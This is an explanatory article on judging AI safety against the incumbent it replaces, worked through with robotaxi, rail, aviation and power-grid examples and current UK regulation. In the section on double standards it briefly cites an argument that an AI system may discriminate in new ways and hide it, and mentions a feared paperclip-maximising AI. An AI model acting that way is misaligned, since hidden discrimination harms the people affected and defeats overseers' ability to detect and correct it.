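# Judging the safety of an AI system against what it replaces

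## Relative and absolute safety standards

There are two basic ways to judge whether an AI system is safe enough when it takes over work from a person, an older process or an earlier AI model. A relative standard compares the system with whatever does the job now, while an absolute standard holds it to a fixed limit, however safe the current arrangement is. The same system can meet one standard and fail the other. Transport and nuclear regulators worked with both kinds of rules long before AI.

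Take a city council that must decide whether a company's robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) may take over trips that human-driven taxis now make. The human-driven taxis are the *incumbent*, meaning the human, process or system now doing the job. The robotaxis are the proposed *replacement*. Suppose the council goes through the crash records and finds that human taxi drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. That figure is the *baseline*, the level of risk that stands for the incumbent in the comparison. (The numbers for this city are invented.)

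Knowing what a system replaces doesn't fully determine the baseline. The council could have counted all drivers instead of taxi drivers, or modelled an ideal driver. UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which govern the approval of automated vehicles, use a standard close to an ideal driver, whereas real crash records include tired and drunk drivers. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that both regulations call a risk unreasonable when it exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

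The baseline is a rate. To estimate how many people will get hurt, the council also needs the *exposure*, which is how much of the activity takes place. At 4 crashes per million miles, 100 million taxi miles a year result in 400 crashes. Suppose robotaxis have only 3 crashes per million miles but are so cheap that taxi travel grows to 150 million miles a year. The city then has 450 taxi crashes a year, even though the risk per mile is lower. Whether the city as a whole is worse off depends on whether the extra 50 million miles replace trips in private cars, which also crash, replace bus trips, or come from trips nobody would otherwise have made.

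### The two rules

Write R_new for the risk of the replacement and R_old for the baseline, both in the same unit. A *relative standard* accepts the replacement if

R_new ≤ R_old + m

where m is a margin that the council fixes in advance. With m at zero, the replacement must be no worse than the incumbent. A positive margin tolerates a shortfall (in medical trials this is the non-inferiority margin). A negative margin demands improvement: with a baseline of 4 and a margin of −1, the robotaxis must get down to 3 crashes per million miles or stay off the road. The "positive risk balance" that *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists among the criteria for automated driving is also a relative standard, with human driving as its baseline.

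An *absolute threshold* accepts the replacement if

R_new ≤ T

where T is a fixed limit. The incumbent's record doesn't appear in it at all. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Nolte and colleagues call a notion of safety "absolute" only if it assumes no risk at all, and "relative" if it allows for tolerable risk. By their definition, the aviation limit of one in a billion is relative because it is above zero. In the more common usage, it is absolute because it stays the same when the incumbent changes.

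Both rules put a ceiling on R_new. The relative ceiling sits at R_old + m and moves with the incumbent, while the absolute one sits at T. So the rules disagree exactly when R_new falls between the two ceilings. With a margin of zero and a limit of 2 injury crashes per million miles, the four possible outcomes look like this:

| Human taxis (R_old) | Robotaxis (R_new) | Relative standard | Absolute threshold (T = 2) |
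|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | accept | accept |
| 4 | 5 | reject | reject |
| 4 | 3 | accept | reject |
| 1 | 1.5 | reject | accept |

In the third row, the human taxi drivers have a poor safety record. Robotaxis would prevent one injury crash per million miles, but they fail to meet the fixed limit, so the more dangerous human drivers stay at work. In the fourth row, the taxi drivers are unusually good. The robotaxis are well within the limit but would have 50% more crashes than the drivers they replace. The same conflict could arise in aviation. A flight-control system that fails twice in ten billion hours might replace one that fails once in ten billion. The new system would be less safe than its predecessor, even though its failure rate would be a fifth of what the limit allows.

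No single job can produce both conflicts. Only the conflict in the third row can occur if the relative ceiling is higher than the absolute one, and only the conflict in the fourth row can occur if it is lower. A council that insisted on both rules would in effect apply the lower ceiling.

### Older relative rules

The best-known relative standard comes from French public transport. It is called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". As Haugen and Rausand state it in *Risk Assessment*, a new guided transport system, such as a metro or tram, must offer a level of risk globally at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. The comparison is between whole systems, and the new one must at least match the existing one but need not improve on it. A decree of May 2003 made the principle binding on urban guided transport under the name GAME (*globalement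 au moins équivalent*), according to STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. A 2017 decree restated it.

"Globally" here means "overall", which allows some trade-offs. Under STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a designer may make up for a weak component with a stronger one elsewhere, or with a maintenance rule. But the guide forbids offsetting a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. It also forbids counting the safety gained when passengers switch from driving to the new line. STRMTG's reason is that this would inevitably lower the standard of safety. Road travel is so much more dangerous than rail that a metro could be less safe than every existing metro and still show a net gain.

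The words "at least" in the principle don't require continuous improvement, although Haugen and Rausand read them that way. A new system exactly as risky as the old one passes, and STRMTG itself describes equivalence as an aim of non-regression. Any pressure to improve comes from a qualifying clause in the 2017 decree's statement of the principle, which requires designers to take account of advances in the state of the art. According to the guide, a purely numerical demonstration also isn't suitable for a whole transport system, because too many factors are involved. In practice, French engineers therefore argue for equivalence hazard by hazard and can seldom just compare two numbers.

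France now also applies GAME to automated road transport, including passenger services in predefined zones, so a French version of the robotaxi city would fall under it. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) says the reference system should itself be an automated road transport system, with at least two years of operation and a good record, so human taxi drivers would not normally qualify. If no suitable automated system exists, the company has to carry out a detailed risk analysis instead. Where regulations or recognised technical standards already cover a hazard, those come first. Under the guide, matching an unsatisfactory reference can't justify putting a new system into service.

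EU rail law has a similar comparison as one route among several. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) gives anyone who proposes a significant change to a railway three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. The second is the reference-system route, which Global Railway Review, a trade magazine, identifies with GAMAB. Its rule is that a system which deviates from the reference system must reach at least the same safety level. The comparison is with a particular system already in use, and that system has to meet conditions of its own:

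- it has proved in use to have an acceptable safety level, and would still qualify for approval today;
- its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system;
- it works under similar operational conditions;
- it works under similar environmental conditions.

The first condition amounts to an absolute test of the incumbent, R_old ≤ T. If the margin m is zero or negative, the replacement must also satisfy R_new ≤ R_old. Together these imply R_new ≤ T, so the conflict in the table's third row cannot arise. If m is positive, a replacement for an incumbent right at the limit could exceed the limit by as much as m.

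The third route, explicit estimation, can involve fixed limits. According to Global Railway Review, the EU method sets maximum failure rates for technical failures with critical or catastrophic consequences. The regulation defines "highly improbable" as at most one failure in a billion operating hours. The independent assessor may not dictate which route the proposer takes. Without the conditions on the reference system, proposers could simply pick the easier test.

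Aviation's "equivalent level of safety" rule sounds like GAMAB but works differently. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2010), the agency can make a finding of equivalent safety, and so certify a design, when the applicant cannot show literal compliance with a regulation but compensating factors make the design equally safe. Early in the Boeing 787 programme, for example, an FAA memorandum (2006) addressed whether the 787-8 flight deck was equivalently safe with its wing-flap control to the right of the thrust control, contrary to the regulation on cockpit controls.

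In such a case, the actual design is compared with the level of safety that the regulation intends, not with an older aircraft. In the notation above, R_old is the risk of a compliant aircraft that the manufacturer never built, so the rule is closer to an absolute threshold than its wording suggests.

### A fixed limit and a cost test

Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, is an absolute threshold that German transport engineers use. Under it, a new transport system must not significantly raise the lowest death rate from technological causes found in any age group. Haugen and Rausand count work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself jobs and sport among those causes. In developed countries, children between 5 and 15 have the lowest rate, which MEM sets at 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. The largest increase allowed is 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of that rate. For a million people exposed to robotaxis,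 the limit would be 10 deaths a year, whether the human-driven taxis they replaced had been killing 2 people a year or 40.

So MEM compares the added risk from the new system with a fixed share of a background death rate. Other fixed limits have similar origins. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts how Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year because people already accept roughly that much risk in everyday life. Existing risks therefore inform the choice of T, but once T is set, the safety record of the particular incumbent has no effect on whether the new system passes.

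The British principle ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is neither a relative nor an absolute standard, because it compares the sacrifice a safety measure requires with its benefit. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the sacrifice required by the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the British Health and Safety Executive, traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The judges required the mine owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The test is deliberately weighted towards safety, so a measure must go ahead even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit.

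ALARP usually operates between two fixed limits. Above the upper limit the risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one nobody has to look for further safety measures. Koessler and colleagues give these limits as 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ per plant-year for the risk of death to a member of the public from a British nuclear plant. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warns that ALARP may be too lax for new technology, because there may be no practicable way to reduce an immature technology's risk to a level people would accept. A firm upper limit would rule out such a technology, but it also makes the rule partly an absolute threshold. The same paper allows that ALARP can also be too strict. The robotaxis, for example, could be far safer than human drivers and well within any fixed limit, yet still fail ALARP because the company had left out a cheap extra sensor.

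### Three kinds of incumbent

GAMAB and the rail regulation developed around engineered systems that replace other engineered systems. An AI system can replace a wider range of things, and what it replaces affects where a baseline can come from.

When an AI system replaces people, the safety record it is judged against combines good and bad performers. Comparison with people is fairly new in safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West note that the classic literature on risk perception, including Starr's work, did not directly compare technical systems with human error, since human labour could not have done the job of a nuclear plant. They oppose making average human performance the acceptable level of risk for AI, arguing in part that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

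An established process is a procedure together with the people and machines that carry it out, such as a hospital routine in which two doctors read every scan independently. The baseline is then the risk of the whole routine. If an AI system replaces the second reader, comparing its error rate with one doctor's is of little use for judging the new routine, because the old routine's safety depended on two readers seldom missing the same thing.

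When a developer replaces one version of a model with the next, the earlier version is the incumbent. Unlike with other incumbents, the developer can run the old and new versions through the same tests on the same day, as long as it keeps the old one. AI companies can also use other baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists human performance, the company's own previous model, a competitor's model and the state of the world at some earlier date as possible baselines for marginal risk, the risk a model adds. A competitor's model may well not be doing the job that the new model would take over, in which case it is a baseline but not an incumbent.

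## When comparison with the incumbent is the right test

The main argument for a relative standard is that rejecting a replacement doesn't make anyone safer. If the council rejects robotaxis with 3 injury crashes per million miles because its limit is 2, people keep riding with human drivers who have 4. Over 100 million miles a year, that means 400 crashes instead of 300.

That reasoning works as long as six things are true:

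1. If the council refuses the replacement, the incumbent keeps running.
2. People use the service as much as they did before.
3. The council can estimate the difference in risk.
4. The incumbent's own risk is tolerable.
5. The two systems cause the same kinds of harm.
6. The council can reverse its decision if it turns out to be wrong.

When one of these fails, the council can often solve the problem by comparing more carefully. In a few cases it also needs a fixed limit.

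### What happens if the council says no

Suppose a suburb has no taxis after midnight, and a company offers to run robotaxis there at 3 injury crashes per million miles. They would be safer than the human taxis downtown, but nobody in the suburb can get one of those then. If the service covers 5 million miles a year, it will have about 15 injury crashes. All 15 are extra if its passengers would otherwise have stayed at home, but if they would have driven home drunk, at say 30 injury crashes per million miles, the robotaxis prevent 135.

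The wrong baseline can also make a test too strict. In a clinic without a radiologist, an AI system might read scans that nobody reads now. It could miss more tumours than a radiologist would and still leave patients much better off. Comparison is still the right test here, but the baseline has to be what these patients would otherwise get.

Sometimes there is a third option besides the incumbent and the replacement. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) illustrates this with what it calls a risk subsidy. In its example, a manufacturer fits all its automated cars with automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The cars cause 10% fewer deaths than the human-driven fleet and so pass a comparison with it, but the whole gain comes from the brakes, and the same cars would be safer with a human driver. Something similar may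 already have happened. In an analysis the paper cites, early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, although they still did much better than the average US vehicle.

### "The Enemy of Good"

A refusal is seldom permanent. A council that turns down today's robotaxi will probably consider a better one in a few years, so it is choosing between starting now and starting later. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, tried to quantify that choice in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

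Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the main findings. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives in "nearly all conditions". In the long term it saved more under every combination of conditions that Kalra and Groves explored, in many cases by over half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article about the research, puts the number of futures at 500 and describes two of them:

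| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human | nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND attributes the benefit of an early launch partly to learning, since the cars improve faster the more miles they drive. But in these two futures, the early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones. Most of the 520,000-life gap must therefore come from the 20-year head start in getting people to switch. If people replaced their cars much faster, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

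The model doesn't estimate how likely each future is. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that it doesn't predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve. The user supplies those figures, along with the growth in driving, the safety trend of ordinary cars and the effect of automated cars on demand for travel. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool for building such scenarios, describes the forces involved as "deeply uncertain". The agreement among 500 futures therefore shows that the result holds across the inputs Kalra and Groves chose, not that waiting is certain to lead to more deaths.

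They did acknowledge that waiting would be nearly harmless if driverless cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible. It looks less implausible now. According to the Changing Lanes newsletter article *Ten Times Safer* (2026), Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo achieved this on a tiny share of the country's traffic. Waymo learned by carrying passengers on public roads, so its record doesn't vindicate waiting, but it suggests that a limited deployment can deliver much of the learning.

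In a passage that Canadian Underwriter quotes, *The Enemy of Good* allows that a standard of "just better" than the average driver may be too permissive, given what people expect of machines, and suggests that a middle ground may save the most lives. Kalra worried that a crash involving even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry. Koopman and Widen overstate the report's conclusion when they read it as essentially arguing that any measurable fall in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner.

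Koopman and Widen also object that early deployment can put today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones. That is a serious objection to launching cars that are worse than human drivers in the hope that they will improve. It has less force against RAND's 10% policy, under which the cars are already safer on launch day, provided the regulator has measured the 10% correctly. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, at the time. RAND states that neither the spouse nor the companies concerned influenced the report.)

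### Safer trips, but many more of them

Suppose the robotaxis cut the crash rate from 4 per million miles to 2, but are so cheap that taxi travel triples from 100 to 300 million miles a year. Taxi crashes rise from 400 to 600 a year, because travel grows by a factor of 3 while the crash rate falls only by a factor of 2. In general, total harm falls only if exposure grows by a factor smaller than R_old / R_new, the old rate of harm divided by the new one.

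The table shows what this does to the city as a whole, depending on where the extra 200 million miles come from. It assumes one passenger per taxi or car and counts crashes across all the affected travel:

| Source of the extra miles | Crashes before | Crashes after |
|---|---|---|
| Trips nobody would have made | 400 | 600 |
| Bus trips, at 0.5 crashes per million passenger miles | 500 | 600 |
| Private car trips, at 4 crashes per million miles | 1,200 | 600 |

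Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, concludes that harm should be measured per head of population, not per mile. Robotaxis shouldn't make the transport system more dangerous overall by adding miles or taking passengers from public transport. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that losing those passengers could threaten funding for buses and trains, and so push still more people into cars.

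A reader of Koopman's article replied that new trips are worth something to the people who make them. The reader pointed out that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on US interstates would also reduce crashes, but society wouldn't accept it. That is a good reply for the trips in the first row, but a weaker one for former bus passengers, who were already getting where they wanted to go, though more slowly. The council can still use a relative standard, but it has to compare total harm across all the travel affected and then decide how much extra harm the new trips are worth.

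### Estimating the difference

According to Koopman and Widen, US drivers have about one fatality per 74 million miles, and UK drivers one per 192 million. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. Even over Waymo's 220 million miles, human drivers at the US average would have had only about three fatalities, too few for a firm comparison. Injuries are far more common, so companies can measure a difference in injury rates much sooner. Koopman (2025) also warns, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list, that every software update potentially invalidates earlier experience.

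None of this favours an absolute threshold, because the council needs an estimate of R_new for that too. A comparison can even be easier. If the police fail to record a fifth of injury crashes for robotaxis and human taxis alike, the ratio of their crash rates is still correct, but both look safer than they are against a fixed limit. When the difference is uncertain, the council can ask for more data, require a bigger improvement or start with fewer cars.

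A fault that strikes the whole fleet at once is harder to deal with. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but Koopman and Widen point out that a bad software update or a power cut at the traffic lights could affect hundreds of robotaxis together. Suppose robotaxis have 200 crashes in a normal year and human taxis have 400. Each year there is also a 1% chance of a faulty update that causes 5,000 robotaxi crashes before the company can withdraw it. This adds an average of 50 crashes a year, so the robotaxis still average fewer crashes than human taxis, 250 against 400. But there is a 90% chance that the first ten years pass without a faulty update, and the record for those years would show only 200 crashes a year. When the fault did come, the city's hospitals would face as many crashes in one day as human taxis cause in twelve years.

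Milder versions have already happened. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a mass stranding of robotaxis attributed to a concert that had overloaded the local mobile network, although the concert wasn't on the street where they stopped.

But shared software also lets the company fix a driving fault in every robotaxi overnight, which no taxi firm can do with its drivers. The company can also send each update to a hundred cars before sending it to ten thousand. A council worried about faults shared by every car could limit how many cars may receive an untried update at once. That limit would be fixed, but the council could still compare the robotaxis' ordinary crash rates with those of taxis.

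### A negligent incumbent

Suppose the city's only taxi firm skips brake inspections and makes its drivers work sixteen-hour shifts. It has 12 crashes per million miles, and the robotaxis that would replace it have 9, so they pass the comparison easily. But the council could also enforce the law against the firm, which might bring human taxis down to 4, and the robotaxis would then be more than twice as dangerous as the human taxis. The EU rail regulation avoids this problem by requiring that the reference system would still qualify for approval. The case for the robotaxis is stronger if the council has no inspectors and can't expect to hire any, since 9 is still better than 12. Even then, it would make sense to approve them only until a decent taxi service is possible.

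The replacement can also be negligent, even if its average safety record is good. A robotaxi fleet might halve road deaths and still kill a pedestrian by running a red light. Koopman and Widen argue that the average is no defence, because courts judge what a driver did in the particular case, and saving a thousand lives doesn't give a person the right to commit one homicide. They want the law to treat a computer driver like a human one and hold the manufacturer responsible. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) extends the idea beyond driving, arguing that AI should meet at least the standard that applies to a social worker deciding on state aid or a nurse diagnosing sepsis.

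### Should machines face a stricter standard than people?

Those proposals would require AI to behave at least as well as a person should. Whether it should have to do better is a separate dispute. The best-known argument against a stricter standard concerns transparency. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) responds to proposals such as one from a House of Lords committee to delay some uses of AI until the systems could fully explain their decisions. It argues that people can't fully explain their decisions either. A loan officer may give sensible reasons for refusing an applicant without knowing that the real cause was the applicant's scruffy clothes. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think AI should only have to give the kind of reasons people give. Requiring more could keep accurate tools out of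 medicine and law while the less accurate people they would replace keep making the decisions.

One can argue in the same way that if the city licenses drivers who have 4 crashes per million miles, it should not demand 0.4 from a machine.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are just as opaque as AI, but denies that this settles the matter. People's hidden thought processes are much alike, and we know from long experience roughly what they lead to, whereas AI systems vary widely and change quickly. In Hill's most extreme example, some writers fear that an AI system might choose to turn the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do. In a more everyday example, people discriminate in fairly predictable ways, while an AI system may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

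Hill adds that people who were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems shouldn't be trusted with our decisions either. Hill therefore avoids a double standard by applying the same test to people and AI, and AI does worse on it. This reply is strongest for new systems and weakens as a particular system builds up a long record, at least until its next major update.

Scale is another reason to ask more of machines. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. Society lets 18-year-olds drive, but they are a small share of drivers, they mature, and other drivers make up for some of their mistakes. A whole city of them could be much more dangerous than today's roads. This is a good argument against admitting a machine just because it drives as well as some licensed human, but not against comparing machines with the average driver, since this fleet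 would fail that comparison.

It can also be much less clear who is accountable when an AI system causes harm than when a person does. A taxi driver who kills someone by running a red light may go to prison. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability onto users and contractors, and counts Uber's automated-vehicle crash among the disasters in which responsibility fell on operators and users. Taxi drivers also have to pass a test that someone else marks, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that an AI developer chooses which risks to consider, sets its own thresholds and then judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

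These are good reasons for outside assessors and clear liability rules, but weaker reasons for demanding a lower crash rate, because even a robotaxi fleet with 0.4 crashes per million miles would injure people who need someone to hold responsible.

### The case for fixed limits

Suppose an AI system replaces the people who run a national power grid. Their mistakes led to 30 deaths a year, and the AI system's lead to 10. But the system also has a small chance each year of shutting down the whole country for months and killing a million people, which the human operators could never have done because they worked in separate control rooms. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, it adds 10 expected deaths a year, and the system's total of 20 is still lower than the operators' 30. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds 100, and the total rises to 110. The national government could not learn from any operating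 record which figure is right before it was too late, and nobody could undo the decision afterwards.

Writers who favour fixed limits on AI risk mostly have dangers of this size in mind. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold set in advance can stop a company from justifying whatever level of risk suits it, and makes the company more likely to act on its risk estimates. But they admit that those estimates are still highly unreliable. So they want companies to rely primarily on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs more safeguards, and to use risk thresholds mainly to set those limits. For the grid, a comparable limit might be that no single AI system may control more than one region. An inspector can check that without knowing the probability of a national blackout.

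Khlaaf and Myers West care most about who sets the limit. Following Starr, the nuclear risk analyst, they argue that technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk, and that institutions accountable to the public should decide how much to tolerate. They accuse AI companies of taking over that decision. Koessler and colleagues, who are otherwise much friendlier to industry, agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds.

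A relative standard has the same problem, because someone still has to decide that the incumbent's risk is acceptable. People may accept the risk of road traffic only because they are used to it.

Khlaaf and Myers West have two objections to using human performance as a yardstick. The first is that AI fails less predictably than people, and the second is that safety concerns the harm a system does while pursuing its purpose, not the purpose itself. The second is a good objection to approving a military targeting system on the grounds that it identifies targets as accurately as an analyst, but it has little force against comparing crash rates, which measure harm directly. Their paper is about military and national-security uses, where rare failures can kill many people, so it isn't surprising that they find comparison with people so inadequate.

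### The hybrid rule

A hybrid rule combines a comparison with an absolute limit. The simplest version applies both to the same risk, but then the council may again have to turn away robotaxis that are safer than its taxi drivers. It is usually better to aim the limit at the harm that the comparison can't handle. Write C_new for the yearly probability that the replacement causes a catastrophe of a kind the incumbent couldn't. The council accepts the replacement if

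R_new ≤ R_old + m and C_new ≤ T

where R covers ordinary harm, as before. The premise whose failure calls for this limit is that the two systems cause the same kinds of harm. The need is greatest when the new harm is also irreversible. Where nobody can estimate C_new, a limit on what the system can do or control has to stand in for it.

If the incumbent is negligent, the council also needs a limit, but on ordinary harm, so that it doesn't accept a bad replacement just because the incumbent's record is bad. If only the remaining premises fail, the council doesn't need an absolute limit on risk. It can compare total harm if use of the service grows, and if there is no incumbent, it can compare the replacement with whatever people would do without it.

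Koopman proposes a longer list of conditions for automated vehicles. Doing no worse than comparable human-driven vehicles is only one of them. Others include obeying the rules of the road, having no unresolved defect that would justify a safety recall, and not shifting risk onto particular groups. A vehicle has to meet every condition, so a very low crash rate can't make up for running red lights. But once a vehicle meets them all, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

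In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, a US group founded by people who had lost relatives in crashes or seen them seriously injured, published a plan with a similar structure. As Changing Lanes describes it, automated vehicles would have to be ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any single operating environment, before full commercial deployment. Both of those tests are comparisons. The fixed part is a separate rule under which regulators could suspend or ban a fleet for persistently breaking traffic law, even if nobody got hurt. (The newsletter's author contributed to the plan and endorses it.)

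A tenfold requirement is open to RAND's objection that more people will die during the wait. To address this, the plan lets companies run supervised pilots earlier, for example once their cars are two and then four times as safe as human drivers. These pilots can prevent some crashes while the companies learn, and a regulator can stop one if it goes wrong, because most taxi drivers are still working. After a full replacement, the drivers may have sold their cars and found other jobs, so suspending the robotaxis could leave the city without taxis.

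## Which human driver is the baseline

Whether an AI system is "as safe as a human driver" depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The council's baseline of 4 injury crashes per million miles is an average that includes some very bad drivers. Suppose people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones drive 5% of the city's miles and have 42 injury crashes per million, while everyone else has 2. Together they average 4, since 0.05 × 42 + 0.95 × 2 = 4. Robotaxis with 3 injury crashes per million miles have 25% fewer than that average, but 50% more than the sober, attentive people who drive the other 95% of the miles.

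Whether these robotaxis make the city safer depends on whose driving they replace. Crashes fall only if impaired or distracted people would have driven more than 2.5% of the replaced miles. That is likely for late-night trips home from bars, and less likely if the robotaxis mostly replace professional drivers who seldom drink on the job.

### Four candidate drivers

Four human drivers keep coming up in the debate. The table ranks them roughly from the least demanding baseline to the most.

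| Baseline driver | Who this is | What a robotaxi must do to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Everyone who drives, including the drunk and distracted | Crash no more often per mile than all drivers together |
| Always attentive | Someone never impaired, tired or distracted | React to sudden danger at least as well |
| Careful and competent | An attentive person who also anticipates hazards and obeys the law | Avoid the dangers a prudent driver would foresee |
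| Never at fault | Someone who never causes a crash | Cause no crashes |

The driver who is never at fault is an odd baseline. Taken literally, it requires zero at-fault crashes however well or badly people drive, which makes it an absolute threshold with T = 0. It also ignores crashes that other people cause. A careful driver avoids some of those by leaving room for others' mistakes, so a robotaxi could meet this standard and still be worse than a careful driver at avoiding them.

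Waymo compares its vehicles with ordinary drivers and also with a model driver called NIEON, for "Non-Impaired, Eyes ON". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) describes NIEON as a hypothetical person who is always attentive and never tired. Waymo puts this driver into a simulation of a dangerous situation. One part of the model estimates how long the driver would take to react once the danger starts to show, and another estimates how they would then brake or steer. Waymo can then compare the result with what its own vehicle did.

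NIEON is a much stricter baseline than the average driver, but it models only reactions. It leaves out what a good driver does before there is anything to react to, such as slowing down outside a school. A simulation that starts the imaginary driver at the robotaxi's speed can't show that the robotaxi was going too fast.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A child near a school steps out 7 metres ahead of a car doing 20 mph, or about 9 metres per second. A robotaxi that reacts in 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared hits the child at about 10 mph. An attentive person who takes a full second to react hits the child at 20 mph, before starting to brake, so the robotaxi is safer by this comparison. But a person who also took a second to react, and had already slowed to 10 mph because of the school, would stop a metre short of the child.

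### From a positive risk balance to a careful driver

An ethics commission on automated driving, set up by the German government in 2016, concluded in its 2017 report that the state should approve the technology only if it causes fewer collisions than human drivers do. This condition is now known as a positive risk balance. It applies to the total number of collisions, so automated cars may cause some crashes that no human driver would have caused, as long as they prevent more than they cause.

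The principle doesn't specify which human drivers to count. If a regulator uses national crash statistics, the baseline is the average driver, helped by whatever emergency braking today's cars have.

UN Regulation No. 157, the 2021 rule on automated lane keeping, instead used the competent and careful driver described earlier. This driver is a standard of conduct, so national statistics don't include a crash rate for such a person.

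In 2022 the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, set out three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

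The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the secretary to write safety principles with two results in view:

- authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers;
- roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than they would otherwise be.

The second aim is close to a positive risk balance, and cars could meet either aim without meeting the other. Cars a little safer than the average driver could improve road safety while falling short of a careful driver. If cars were as safe as a careful driver but brought enough extra traffic, they could still increase the number of people hurt, and so fail the second aim if "road safety" means total harm rather than harm per mile.

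### Britain's draft principles

In June 2026 the government opened a consultation on a draft of those principles. The draft sets the standard at the Act's minimum, the level of a careful and competent driver, although some earlier respondents had called that unambitious for a machine. The Department for Transport argues that this standard is already above the level of the average driver, who may be impaired, distracted or careless. It cites Waymo's American crash record as evidence that current vehicles already beat the average, which suggests that the best companies could easily meet an average-driver standard.

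The department has two arguments against setting a higher standard. One is that a stricter British standard would go beyond the international rules and delay cars that it expects to save lives. The other is that nobody has defined a better-than-careful driver. When the department asked what such a driver would do, many answers were the same as for a careful driver.

The argument about delay is reasonable if cars that meet the lower standard save lives. The argument about definitions is weak, because the department found no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. People at its six public workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. One participant suggested using the advanced driving exam as the benchmark, and others liked the idea. That exam would at least be a demanding standard that examiners already know how to apply.

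The department's answer to the ambiguity is to test behaviour. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively, adapting to road and weather conditions and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. Two British agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering something similar for automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. A regulator can run tests like these in simulation, on a track and on the road before the vehicle has any crash record, which is a big practical advantage.

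The department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers and the roads will become safer. Driving tests for people rest on similar reasoning, which works fairly well because examiners can take so much for granted. For example, someone who merges and parks competently also knows what a person lying in the road is. A machine might pass all of an examiner's tests and still fail at something no examiner would think to check.

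The draft contains no numerical target. Respondents had suggested requiring vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform as well as the safest few per cent of them. The department replies that small pilot fleets won't produce enough data for statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Safety also varies between types of road, some police forces have had problems recording crashes, and crash statistics arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle.

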